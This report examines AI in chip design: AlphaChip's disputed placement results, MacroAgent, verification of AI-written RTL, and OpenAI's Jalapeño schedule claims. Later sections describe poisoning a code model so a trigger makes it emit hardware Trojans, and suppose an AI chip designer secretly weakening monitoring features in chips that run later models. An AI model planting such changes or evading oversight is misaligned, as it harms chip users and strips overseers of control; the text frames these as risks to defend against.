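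Across nine combinations of design and process, annealing produced shorter routed wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and the lowest cost-function value of any method in six. AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in six of the nine, by the researchers' count. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of nine combinations and used less processor time than annealing or AlphaChip. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, it took 2.6 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and about 21,500 for AlphaChip, counting each GPU as ten processors. Only RePlAce used less, at 0.3.

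Pre-training helped in one important case, a design with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded with Google's pre-trained network. Annealing still got a slightly better score (0.693 compared with 0.707, where lower is better) and took about 10 hours, compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

Timing also varied widely between repeated runs. In nine AlphaChip runs on Ariane, the cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. A comparison of single runs could therefore favour either method by luck.

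The code is also disputed. Google provides two parts only as compiled programs, including the one that scores layouts, and has not released the TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues still call AlphaChip fully open-source because anyone can run all the steps. They say another Google team reproduced the results, and they complain that the UCSD group ignored more than ten requests for files from the 2023 study. The UCSD researchers have published the data and scripts for the new study. As of November 2025, they knew of no successful reproduction outside Google.

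Most of the participants have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce. Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and did not disclose in his article that he had co-authored the unpublished Google study. He also repeated allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a former Google employee. Google's researchers deny them, citing a court declaration that the employee admitted having no evidence. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper for months and did not retract it, but published an addendum from its authors instead of a correction.

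On public designs, the evidence now favours annealing and commercial software over AlphaChip. It doesn't show how well AlphaChip performs inside Google, where it can train on earlier versions of the blocks it will place. Markov suggests that Google may use it on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars and say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Repeated use in TPUs is good evidence that the layouts are usable and save engineers' time, but not that another method would have done worse. The updated study also tested the method from 2021 and left out results with a newer cell placer that Google now recommends. An independent blind test on recent TPU blocks could settle most of these questions.

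### AlphaEvolve and the TPU

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A Gemini language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next prompt.

Google applied AlphaEvolve to a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit that engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog to remove unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google added the change to an upcoming TPU. The white paper gives no figure for the area or power saved. According to the paper, the synthesis tools also made the same improvement on their own, so the change to the finished chip may have been very small. OpenAI has since reported area savings in its own chip from a similar search.

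The gains in software were larger. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit the TPU, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5% of training time, because running 23% faster saves 19% of the kernel's time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for the attention step of a language model 32% faster on GPUs. Google reports that this kind of work took days instead of months.

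### Nvidia's standard cells

Every new manufacturing process needs a new library of standard cells, and engineers traditionally draw many of them by hand. Nvidia automated much of this work with NVCell, which Mark Ren and colleagues described in 2021. The program uses simulated annealing to arrange the transistors in a cell, then tries different routes for the wires. A network trained by reinforcement learning fixes the remaining violations of the factory's rules. This step works like a game because a rule checker can immediately count how many violations are left.

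In a 2022 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that about ten people used to spend most of a year moving a cell library to a new manufacturing process, and that a program running on a couple of GPUs could now do it in a few days. The program completed 92% of the cells without errors, and 12% were smaller than the human versions. People still had to finish the other 8%, which probably included many of the hardest cells. The saving in labour is large, but these are Nvidia's own figures and cover only the library. The chip itself would be finished sooner only if its designers had been waiting for the cells.

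### When a language model writes the algorithm

Zang and colleagues divide AI research on layout into models that solve the problem directly, as AlphaChip does, and agents that write scripts for existing tools. In a newer approach, a language model writes part of the solving program. *MacroAgent* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to macro legalisation, which removes overlaps after a fast placer has chosen rough positions for the macros.

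MacroAgent first groups nearby macros of similar size. It draws an outline around each group, fills the outline with a regular grid, and assigns each macro to a grid position in a way that minimizes total movement. Finally, it separates groups that overlap. Choosing the outline is difficult because a neat rectangle leaves few awkward gaps between macros but may move them far from where the placer put them, while a loose outline keeps them closer to those positions but leaves more gaps.

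The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write programs that draw the outline. They chose this part because they could score it immediately, by the regularity of the layout and the distance the macros moved. The model wrote 10 initial programs. In each of 20 further rounds, it received earlier programs with their scores and pictures of their layouts, and wrote five more: two that explored new ideas and three that repaired, tuned or simplified an old one. In one day, the model wrote 110 programs. The search kept only the 8 that beat all the others on at least one test case.

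Those eight programs use different geometric ideas. One connects the centres of the macros with the shortest network of lines and thickens the lines into an outline, and another marks the occupied squares on a grid. All eight are ordinary Python code that an engineer can read and run without the language model. AlphaChip, by contrast, trains for hours on each new block.

The researchers measured regularity by counting the channels, or gaps, between macros. For N macros in a square array, the minimum is roughly 2√N − 2, with the square root rounded down, and the score is this minimum divided by the actual number of channels. One version of Ariane has 133 macros, so the minimum is 2 × 11 − 2 = 20. The standard method in DREAMPlace, a widely used open-source placer, scored 0.13, or about 150 channels. MacroAgent scored 0.67, or about 30 channels.

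On five public designs, MacroAgent's routed wires were 5% shorter on average than DREAMPlace's. It also removed all the overlaps in five harder designs that the researchers had not used in the search, whereas DREAMPlace failed on three and a method based on annealing failed on one. On BlackParrot, however, MacroAgent's wires were 1% longer than DREAMPlace's, with more congestion.

When the researchers completed the layouts with Cadence's commercial tools, MacroAgent's wires were 2.9% shorter than those from DREAMPlace's legalisation, and total lateness was lower by an average of 68.3%. That average gives a lot of weight to designs that were already almost on time. Lateness fell by 96% on a design that started with a total of only 1.6 nanoseconds, but by 13% on one that started with 1,207 nanoseconds. Power barely changed. MacroAgent shortened the wires by 1.8% when used within Cadence's own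 placement flow, and that figure is a better guide to what a company with commercial tools might gain.

MacroAgent also had up to 20 attempts at each design, and the comparison with DREAMPlace used the attempt with the shortest wires. The attempts differed little, so choosing the best one probably explains only a small part of the advantage. People still chose the four steps, the scores and the example solutions, and the model improved the one step whose results a program could measure immediately.

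## Checking AI-written hardware for errors and hidden changes

Agents and search programs now produce circuits faster than engineers can read them. Engineers decide which circuits to trust by running a series of checks, most of them automatic. The table lists the checks in their usual order, each with a fault in the 4-bit counter that it could miss.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it could miss |
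|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the outputs were correct for the inputs tried | a return to 0 after 7, if the test stops after seven ticks |
| Coverage | the tests exercised this much of the design | a counter that counts down, if nothing checks the outputs |
| Assertions | no test broke a written rule | a reset that does nothing, if no rule mentions reset |
| Formal proof | the rules hold in every reachable state | a counter that stops at 15, if someone wrote that rule by mistake |
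| Equivalence checking | two versions of the design behave identically | a three-bit counter that synthesis turned into gates correctly |
| Tests on silicon | the chip worked under the conditions tried | a fault that appears only at an untested voltage |

### Why testing alone isn't enough

A 32-bit adder takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2^64 possible input pairs, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Even a finished chip that added a new pair on every tick of a 5 GHz clock would need about 117 years. Flip-flops, which an adder doesn't have, would multiply the number of cases.

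Random tests quickly find a fault that affects many inputs. If one bit of the sum is always 0, about half of all random pairs give a wrong answer. But if the adder fails on only one pair of inputs, an hour of random tests at a billion a second has about a one in five million chance of finding it. Engineers therefore add tests for the cases where designers often make mistakes, such as the largest numbers and long chains of carries, but these tests help only with the mistakes the engineers think of.

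### What coverage and assertions add

Coverage shows engineers which parts of a design their tests haven't reached, but not whether the outputs were correct. The simple testbench from the first section runs every line of the counter and switches every bit of the count on and off, but it prints the results without checking them. A counter that counted down would get the same coverage. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete.

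Many open designs lack good test coverage. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark built from hardware projects, reports that the projects' own testbenches covered a median of about 67% of the design and contained a median of one assertion.

An assertion is a rule about a circuit's signals that a tool can check automatically. This one requires the counter to go to 0 on the tick after it reaches 15:

```verilog
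assert property (@(posedge clk) count == 15 |=> count == 0);
```

A counter that stops at 15 breaks the rule, but one that returns to 0 after 7 never does, because after a reset it never reaches 15. Engineers call such a result vacuous, meaning that the rule holds only because its condition never occurs. Formal tools can detect this by checking separately whether the count can ever reach 15. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists vacuous proofs among the common problems with assertions written by language models, along with redundant rules and inflated coverage figures.

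### How a proof avoids trying every input

A formal tool can prove an adder correct without adding every pair of numbers, because addition has a regular structure. Each bit of the sum depends on one bit from each number and on the carry from the position below:

sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁

cᵢ = aᵢbᵢ + aᵢcᵢ₋₁ + bᵢcᵢ₋₁

Here ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the second line gives 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1.

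Suppose a program works through both numbers from the lowest bit upwards. After 20 positions it has read 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible combinations. These bits affect the rest of the addition only through whether they produce a carry, so the program can merge the combinations into two cases and continue.

A binary decision diagram is a graph that records this kind of merging. Each node tests one input bit and leads to one of two further nodes, and the program stores identical parts only once. *PolyAdd* (Drechsler, 2020) shows that the diagram for sum bit i, counting from 0, needs at most 3i + 7 nodes. For a 32-bit adder, that is at most 100 nodes for the top bit and 1,712 for all 32 bits together.

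For a fixed order of the input bits, every function has exactly one fully merged diagram. The tool builds one diagram from the rules of addition and another from the circuit's gates. If they are identical, the circuit gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. If they differ, the tool can use the difference to find a pair that the circuit adds incorrectly.

This works well only for some circuits, and no known method is fast for all circuits. Drechsler proved that the diagrams stay small at every step for three common adder designs, but diagrams of this kind are poorly suited to multipliers. That is a serious limit for AI accelerators, which consist largely of multipliers, so engineers need other methods or have to split the proof into smaller parts.

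For circuits with memory, a tool can often use induction. The tool proves that a rule holds after reset, and that if the rule holds on one clock tick, it also holds on the next.

### A proof still needs a correct specification

A proof shows only that a circuit obeys the rules someone wrote. If an engineer mistakenly writes that the counter must stop at 15, the tool will prove that a counter that stops at 15 is correct. Rules can also be incomplete. For example, the formulas for the 32 sum bits don't define what a processor should do when the result needs a 33rd bit.

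Language models can now write many of the proofs, which leaves people more time to examine the rules. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translated six hardware designs into the proof language Lean and produced 403 theorems about them, with a language model's help. A small program called the Lean kernel checks every step of such proofs and rejects any invented or faulty step, even one that looks convincing.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, extended this approach to a chip. Over five weeks, he directed a group of AI agents that wrote software, proofs and a RISC-V processor, and he submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many small designs together. He reviewed what the agents had set out to prove but read none of the proofs. He also had the agents restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the restatement followed from the original.

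The proofs covered only part of the chip. In the first version Hickey submitted, 288 of 902 flip-flops (32%) came from designs that agents had generated from proven descriptions, and agents wrote the rest as ordinary RTL. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so other engineers may find it harder to judge whether a theorem means what they intended.

Equivalence checking starts after the RTL is finished. Liu and colleagues argue that if an agent's optimised network of gates fails this check, the layout stage should reject it, even if the agent reports success. The check can't detect errors in the original RTL.

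### When one model writes both the design and the tests

Suppose a model misreads one specification in 20. If a separate tester also misreads one in 20, and their mistakes are independent, both will misread only one specification in 400, and the faulty design will pass only if they make the same mistake. If the model also writes the test from its own misreading, nearly all of its faulty designs may pass, which is close to one design in 20.

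Mistakes in tests can also cause false alarms. *VHDLSuite* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 64-bit counter that a language model translated correctly on the first attempt. The model's testbench sampled the output at the wrong time and contained a wrong expected value, so the correct circuit failed three times. The model eventually corrected the testbench, but it could instead have changed the correct circuit to match the wrong value.

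*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of shared errors. The researchers gave agents the specifications of 95 designs and asked for a complete testbench for each, including a reference model. The agents could run their tests on a correct version of the circuit but couldn't see its code. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, wrote testbenches that accepted the correct circuit for 90 designs. But for 26 of those 90, the reference model was wrong when the researchers tried inputs the agent hadn't tested.

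Human teams have the same problem. The developers of Vortex, an open-source GPU, also maintain a software model of it. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification* (Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two instruction by instruction and found faults in both. But if the developers misunderstood something, the circuit and the model may both give the same wrong answer. Spike, the RISC-V simulator that Design Conductor used, is independent of both and matched all 11,076 results it could check. Spike can't run the instructions that control Vortex's parallel threads, so there is no independent reference for the part of the design that makes it a GPU.

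There are several ways to reduce shared errors:

- **An independent reference model.** Spike also served this purpose when Design Conductor debugged its processor.
- **Deliberate faults.** Moussa and colleagues regularly corrupt a value or drop a write to confirm that their checks fail when they should. This measures the tests but can't reveal a requirement that everyone has misread.
- **Properties written by people.** An engineer can write a few short rules for the most important behaviour before the model starts. People also misread specifications, but probably not always in the same way as the model.
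- **Separation.** The system in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) writes its tests from the specification without seeing the RTL. The tests can't copy a mistake in the code, though they can still repeat a misreading.

A model can also check its own tests by writing several versions of the circuit. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes CorrectBench, which compares a testbench's results across such versions. If nearly all of them fail the same test, the test is probably wrong. This catches occasional mistakes, but not a misreading of the specification that appears in every version.

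### How well AI-written tests find bugs

Wan, Su and colleagues (2026) built *ChatTest*, a system of several agents that divides a specification into functions, writes tests for each one and adds more where coverage is low. On 20 open designs with up to 4,473 lines of code, its tests ran 80% of the lines, compared with 55% for UVLLM, the best earlier system. Toggle coverage, the share of signal bits that switched both ways, was 73%, compared with 32% for UVLLM. Line coverage was therefore 1.46 times UVLLM's and toggle coverage 2.28 times, but the paper's abstract swaps these two ratios.

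Those are large improvements on difficult designs, but Wan and colleagues didn't measure how many bugs the tests caught. In DVBench, Codex's testbenches reached at least 90% on all four coverage measures for 35 designs, but for 10 of those designs they missed at least one of ten planted bugs. One type of planted bug makes a queue ignore a value that repeats the previous one. A test may send the queue thousands of random values and run every line of the queue's code without sending the same value twice in a row.

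To succeed in DVBench, a testbench had to accept the correct circuit, catch all ten planted bugs, reach 90% on the four coverage measures and contain an exact reference model. Codex wrote testbenches that did this for 20 of the 95 designs (21%). It caught 86% of the bugs on average, so the low success rate partly reflects the strict standard. A verification engineer would still have to find the other 14% without a list of them.

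Established human-written tests miss bugs too, and language models can help find them. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 564 bugs into four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and ran the project's own functional tests. The tests missed 241 (43%). After excluding duplicates, bugs that had no effect and bugs that were never triggered during the tests, 68 remained that changed the circuit's outputs while every test passed. One block's tests, for example, never measure how long a pulse is delayed.

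Claude Opus 5.5 then compared recordings of the signals with the specification, without seeing the RTL. It detected the effects of 55 of the 68 bugs and wrote assertions to confirm them. The researchers counted a bug as found only if a formal tool showed that an assertion failed on the faulty design and held on the original. By this standard, the system found 41 bugs with the recordings and 11 without them.

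Of the 167 assertions, 86 were also wrong about the original design, often because OpenTitan's documentation contradicted its RTL. The researchers could discard these automatically because they had the original. A real project has no bug-free version to compare against, so an engineer would have to examine each failure.

In *AssertGen* (2025), automatically written assertions caught 15% of the bugs inserted into a circuit for SHA3, a cryptographic function, compared with 11% for the best alternative. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) warns that AI-written assertions may refer to the wrong signal, clock or reset, so its researchers validated each one before using it.

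Companies report larger gains but give less detail. In July 2026 Synopsys announced an automatic debugging system, developed with Microsoft, that traces failed tests to their causes. AMD was evaluating Synopsys's autonomous workflows for its own next products. Synopsys said the debugging system shortened the debugging cycle by 25 to 40% in early evaluations, but didn't say in the announcement which designs those evaluations used or how often the system identified the right cause.

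The same month, Synopsys claimed that a verification agent built with Nvidia's technology reached validated RTL up to 50 times faster, and with 20% more coverage, than workflows that didn't use Synopsys' agents. These are also vendor figures, and the company didn't say how many bugs the agent found or missed.

### Circuits that work but aren't secure

A circuit can meet its functional specification and still be insecure. For example, an encryption block may produce the correct output but leave the secret key in memory, where the next user can read it. A test that checks only the output would miss this flaw. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) notes that such flaws are difficult or impossible to patch once the chip is made.

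Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, tested five language models on 98 designs from open-source chip projects, each in four hardware languages. The models received a description of what the circuit should do, without its security requirements. Their circuits passed the functional tests 73 to 79% of the time but the security tests only 14 to 35% of the time, and 8 to 32% passed both.

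The researchers left out the security requirements because real projects often keep them in separate files, as OpenTitan does with its list of 283 security measures. An engineer who saw only the functional description might also miss these requirements, so part of the gap comes from the information the models were given. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

When the prompt named the relevant type of weakness, the security pass rate rose to 56–64%, but the functional pass rate fell to about the same range. A system that worked out specific security requirements and then revised the code passed both tests 62% of the time. In another benchmark, *HardSecBench* (2026), models passed 45% of the security tests for Verilog and 38% of those for firmware. A company that uses these models therefore needs to write down its security requirements and test for them separately.

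### Poisoned data and hardware Trojans

An attacker could also make a model write insecure circuits by adding harmful examples to the public code it learns from. *SafeTune* (2026) describes how the resulting model writes normal circuits for most requests but a malicious one when the request contains a particular trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. A normal benchmark is unlikely to reveal the problem, because its requests don't contain the trigger.

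*SafeTune* presents a defence that looks for suspicious examples before training. *RTLGuard* (2026) and *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) propose other defences. In their review of Verilog generation, Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that research on defences lags behind research on attacks.

This kind of malicious circuit is called a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change that makes a chip misbehave under chosen conditions. Trojans could also come from a dishonest engineer, a supplier of ready-made blocks or a factory. Random tests are unlikely to find a Trojan because they are unlikely to create the conditions that trigger it, just as they are unlikely to try the one pair of inputs that a faulty adder gets wrong.

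Where a Trojan enters the design determines which checks can find it. If someone changes the gates after synthesis, an equivalence check against the RTL should expose the difference. If the Trojan is already in the RTL, the synthesized gates contain it too, so the check passes. A Trojan added at the factory comes after all the checks on the design files, so finding it requires tests or physical inspection of finished chips.

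Language models can help search the RTL for Trojans. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses one to turn each module and line of code into numbers, from which a second program learns to recognise and locate Trojans. The researchers built a collection of more than 17,000 designs with four families of Trojan for training and testing. A good score on such a collection shows that the detector recognises Trojans like those it has seen, but is much weaker evidence that it would find a new kind.

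### When AI helps design the chips it runs on

An accelerator with a rare arithmetic fault could spoil months of training or change a model's answers without any visible failure. A security flaw could let one customer read another's data or let a thief copy a model's parameters. An ordinary mistake could cause either problem. An AI that designs chips could also weaken features that let people monitor or limit how a chip is used, if the AI had goals of its own or an attacker had poisoned it. A company may install hundreds of thousands of chips with the same design, so one hidden change could affect them all.

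Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the source code may not expose such a change. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it added a back door to other programs and the same alteration to every new version of itself. The source code of the programs and the compiler would look clean. He concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves, however carefully they read the source.

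AI chip design could form a loop like the one in Thompson's compiler. A model writes part of a chip and operates the layout tools, and the finished chip runs the next model, which helps design the next chip. Engineers who read only the RTL wouldn't see a change made at a later stage. The comparison is limited because the compiler reproduced its alteration exactly, while a hidden change in a chip would have to survive new RTL, a new manufacturing process and new checks in each generation.

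Nobody can build every tool personally, so a practical approach is to use checks that are unlikely to fail in the same way. A company could run equivalence checks with software from a different supplier than its synthesis tool, and keep the design agent from changing either tool. It could also have people write the main security rules, ask a model from another developer to review the RTL, and run the most important checks on older computers whose chips the AI didn't help design. Rules requiring human approval, discussed in a later section, can make these checks mandatory.

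Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, is small enough for specialists to examine in full, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof. They still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the statement that the model proved.

In Hickey's project, three agents each built one of the checkers for his hardware. The checkers disagreed twice, which revealed problems that a single checker might have missed. But agents that use the same or similar models may share blind spots, so their checkers aren't necessarily independent.

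No AI model is publicly known to have planted a hidden change in a manufactured chip. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because few chips so far contain much AI-written RTL and a successful Trojan would be hard to notice.

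## Judging company claims that AI sped up an AI chip

A company that says AI shortened a chip project is comparing the project with one that never happened, in which the same people designed the same chip without AI. Nobody can observe that second project, so outsiders have to estimate how much of the difference AI could explain. They can ask five questions about any such claim:

- When did the clock start and stop? It could start with the first hire, the architecture or the first line of RTL, and stop at tape-out or at the first delivery.
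- What is the comparison, and does it cover the same stages of a similar chip?
- Which tasks did AI do, and which models did the team have at the time?
- What else was different, such as the people, the budget or the amount of reused circuitry?
- Who measured the result, and can anyone else check it?

The best-known claim concerns Jalapeño, a chip for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into manufactured chips. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance custom chip. It credited close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models, which it said had sped up parts of the design.

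### Nine months or sixteen

The announcement doesn't define "initial design". OpenAI was more specific in August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, and the team already had an architecture concept in late 2024. In the SemiAnalysis article *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Fortune (2024) was already reporting on the project in October 2024.

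The figures are compatible because they start at different points. The first and last dates in this table come from counting back from November 2025.

| Start of the clock | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | July 2024 | 16 |
| Architecture concept | October to December 2024 | 11 to 13 |
| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 |

Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* puts a fast project for a leading accelerator at 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years for the same stages. Jalapeño took 11 to 13 months from concept to tape-out, so it was 1.4 to 3.3 times as fast as the baselines. Dividing two to three years by nine months gives a speedup of 2.7 to 4 times, but that includes architecture work for the other chips and excludes it for Jalapeño. The baselines are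 also rules of thumb, not measurements of similar projects.

Nine months from the first RTL is still very fast. Huxiu, citing interviews with experts, reports that writing and verifying the RTL for a complex chip can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project, excluding later layout work.

Development time also depends on which event counts as the end. OpenAI taped out A0, the first version of its chip, in November 2025. Shan and colleagues report that a second version, B0, was at the factory in August 2026, with about 25% better performance per watt. If OpenAI ships B0, the design its customers use will have taken up to two years from the first hiring. OpenAI planned to install the first systems by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of 2027. They also mention a different nine-month period, from tape-out to the first published results, which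 is easy to confuse with OpenAI's figure.

### What AI did, and which models could have done it

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes AI's role in general terms. The company says the models explored ways to implement circuits, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and optimised the arithmetic circuits.

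According to Futurum, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said at a Synopsys event that his engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing closure and area. He said other AI programs read the logs, look for the cause of a failure and change the settings for the next run. ServeTheHome reports that the team could still make major changes on the day of the RTL freeze. A team that can change a chip so late can adapt it to newer language models, a benefit that schedule figures in months don't include. According to Huxiu, conventional EDA software still did the final sign-off.

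The most specific public estimate of the time saved came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in October 2025. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans* quotes him as saying that human designers could have found all the optimisations. He said the experts already had them on their lists but would have needed another month to get to about 20 of them. If that month would have lengthened the schedule, AI cut it from ten months to nine, a saving far smaller than the gap between Jalapeño and the usual baselines. Brockman was talking only about optimisations, so any time saved on verification would be extra.

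Models that didn't exist in November 2025 can't have shaped A0, and most of its design was fixed even earlier, at the RTL freeze. Shan and colleagues write that models like GPT-5.6 Sol helped design Jalapeño, but that model came out in 2026, so it could have helped only with B0 or the software. OpenAI credits "earlier generations" of its models with helping to design the chip and its latest ones with helping to program it. A0 provides no evidence that current models can do much more of the design work, though they may be able to.

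### How much of the chip AI saved

Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI assistance reduced the area of the vector units by 8% and of the matrix engines by 10%. A matrix engine multiplies tables of numbers, while a vector unit applies one operation to a whole row of numbers. To convert these figures into a share of the chip, multiply each reduction by the part of the die that the circuit occupies:

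share of die saved = (matrix share × 10%) + (vector share × 8%)

OpenAI hasn't published the two shares, so the table uses three guesses. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that the compute die measures about 840 square millimetres.

| Assumed matrix share | Assumed vector share | Die saved | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
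| 20% | 10% | 2.0% + 0.8% = 2.8% | 24 mm² |
| 40% | 15% | 4.0% + 1.2% = 5.2% | 44 mm² |
| 50% | 20% | 5.0% + 1.6% = 6.6% | 55 mm² |

A saving of a few percent is useful on a die this large, because lithography machines can't expose one much larger. OpenAI says it used the space to fit in more computing power. Making matrix engines 10% smaller lets about 11% more fit in the same area (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). The extra engines help most when the chip processes a long prompt and less when it generates an answer, because memory speed usually limits generation.

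At Hot Chips, OpenAI also reported a 56% improvement in a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, though ServeTheHome, which reported the figure, didn't specify whether the improvement was in power, performance or area. A gain that large on one small circuit could amount to a saving of a few percent on the whole chip.

The starting point for these comparisons is also unclear. ServeTheHome calls it a human baseline, while Shan and colleagues refer to the "initial blocks". If those blocks were early drafts that engineers would have improved anyway, the figures overstate what AI added to the finished chip. Brockman's remark that the experts had the same ideas on their lists suggests this is at least partly true.

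### Kernels written after tape-out

AI's contribution to the software is easier to measure, because engineers can run the old and new code on the same chip. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels by human experts on selected parts of its GPT-OSS model, including attention and the mixture-of-experts calculation.

OpenAI says these figures don't apply to the whole model. If a fraction f of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole model's speedup is:

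speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If the selected parts account for half of the model's original running time, making them 1.5 times as fast makes the whole model 1.2 times as fast, and making them 1.8 times as fast makes it 1.29 times as fast. OpenAI doesn't say how long the experts had worked on their versions.

This work came after tape-out, so it can't explain the nine months, but it shortened the wait for a useful chip. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help get good performance in two months from three open-weight models that weren't in its original production plan. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings in less than two weeks. They also report that Codex wrote efficient kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention without help from the kernel engineers, although people had worked closely on earlier kernels.

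### Other reasons for the speed

Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, but many of the people behind it had worked on chips before. Ho had helped build several generations of Google's TPU and co-founded a company that made chip verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*.

Broadcom brought experience and finished components to OpenAI's chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom speeds up projects by reusing its logic in chips for different customers. Futurum adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing advanced packaging, much of it for Google's TPUs.

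The design itself may have saved time. OpenAI started from scratch, so the chip didn't have to run older software. Its die also appears to consist largely of repeated regions, which engineers can design and verify once and then copy. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent heavily and made pragmatic choices.

Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on custom AI chips for much longer than OpenAI with less success, so money and patience alone aren't enough. But that comparison doesn't show how much of OpenAI's success came from its models rather than its people, its partner or its choice of design. Futurum expects that a project missing any one of the main ingredients would probably take close to the usual time, which is only an analyst's judgement but a reasonable one.

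### Evidence that would isolate AI's share

A company could measure AI's effect by randomly dividing similar blocks of one chip between engineers who use agents and engineers who don't. It would record the hours and calendar days each block took, the block's power, performance and area after layout, and any bugs found later. Random assignment prevents the company from giving the easiest blocks to the agents. Engineers would still learn from each other, which would make the measured difference too small.

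The company would also have to publish which task determined its tape-out date. Suppose agents cut the verification of one block from 14 weeks to 10, but the team has to wait 16 weeks for a memory interface. The agents save four weeks of engineering work without bringing tape-out forward. If the interface arrived after 8 weeks instead, the same saving would make tape-out four weeks earlier.

Broadcom could also compare how long OpenAI's first chip took with how long other customers' first chips took on similar processes. This would account for Broadcom's own experience, but not for the strength of OpenAI's team. Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip takes less time than its first. But the second project starts with tested circuits, a trained team and better models, so a faster tape-out wouldn't show which of these made the difference.

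### How well Jalapeño performs

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public test for AI servers. Latency in the table is the time to complete a request.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak throughput per kilowatt | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times as high | 1.7 times lower |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times as high | 3.6 times lower |
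| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times as high | 3.4 times lower |

These figures come from dividing throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño processes 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 11,781. Multiplying by rated power gives about 13,700 tokens per second for Jalapeño and 16,500 for the GB300, so the Nvidia chip processes more tokens per package. OpenAI prefers to compare throughput per kilowatt, which Shan and colleagues consider sensible because electricity limits how many chips OpenAI's data centres can run.

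OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño has 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 at one setting (12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, compared with 118). The ratio is correct, but the GB300 has very little total throughput at that setting because it is answering each user as fast as it can. Few operators would run a GB300 that way.

In the table's comparisons, both chips produce one token at a time. Nvidia's chips can also use multi-token prediction, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. According to ServeTheHome, turning this on for the GB300 only reduces Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency.

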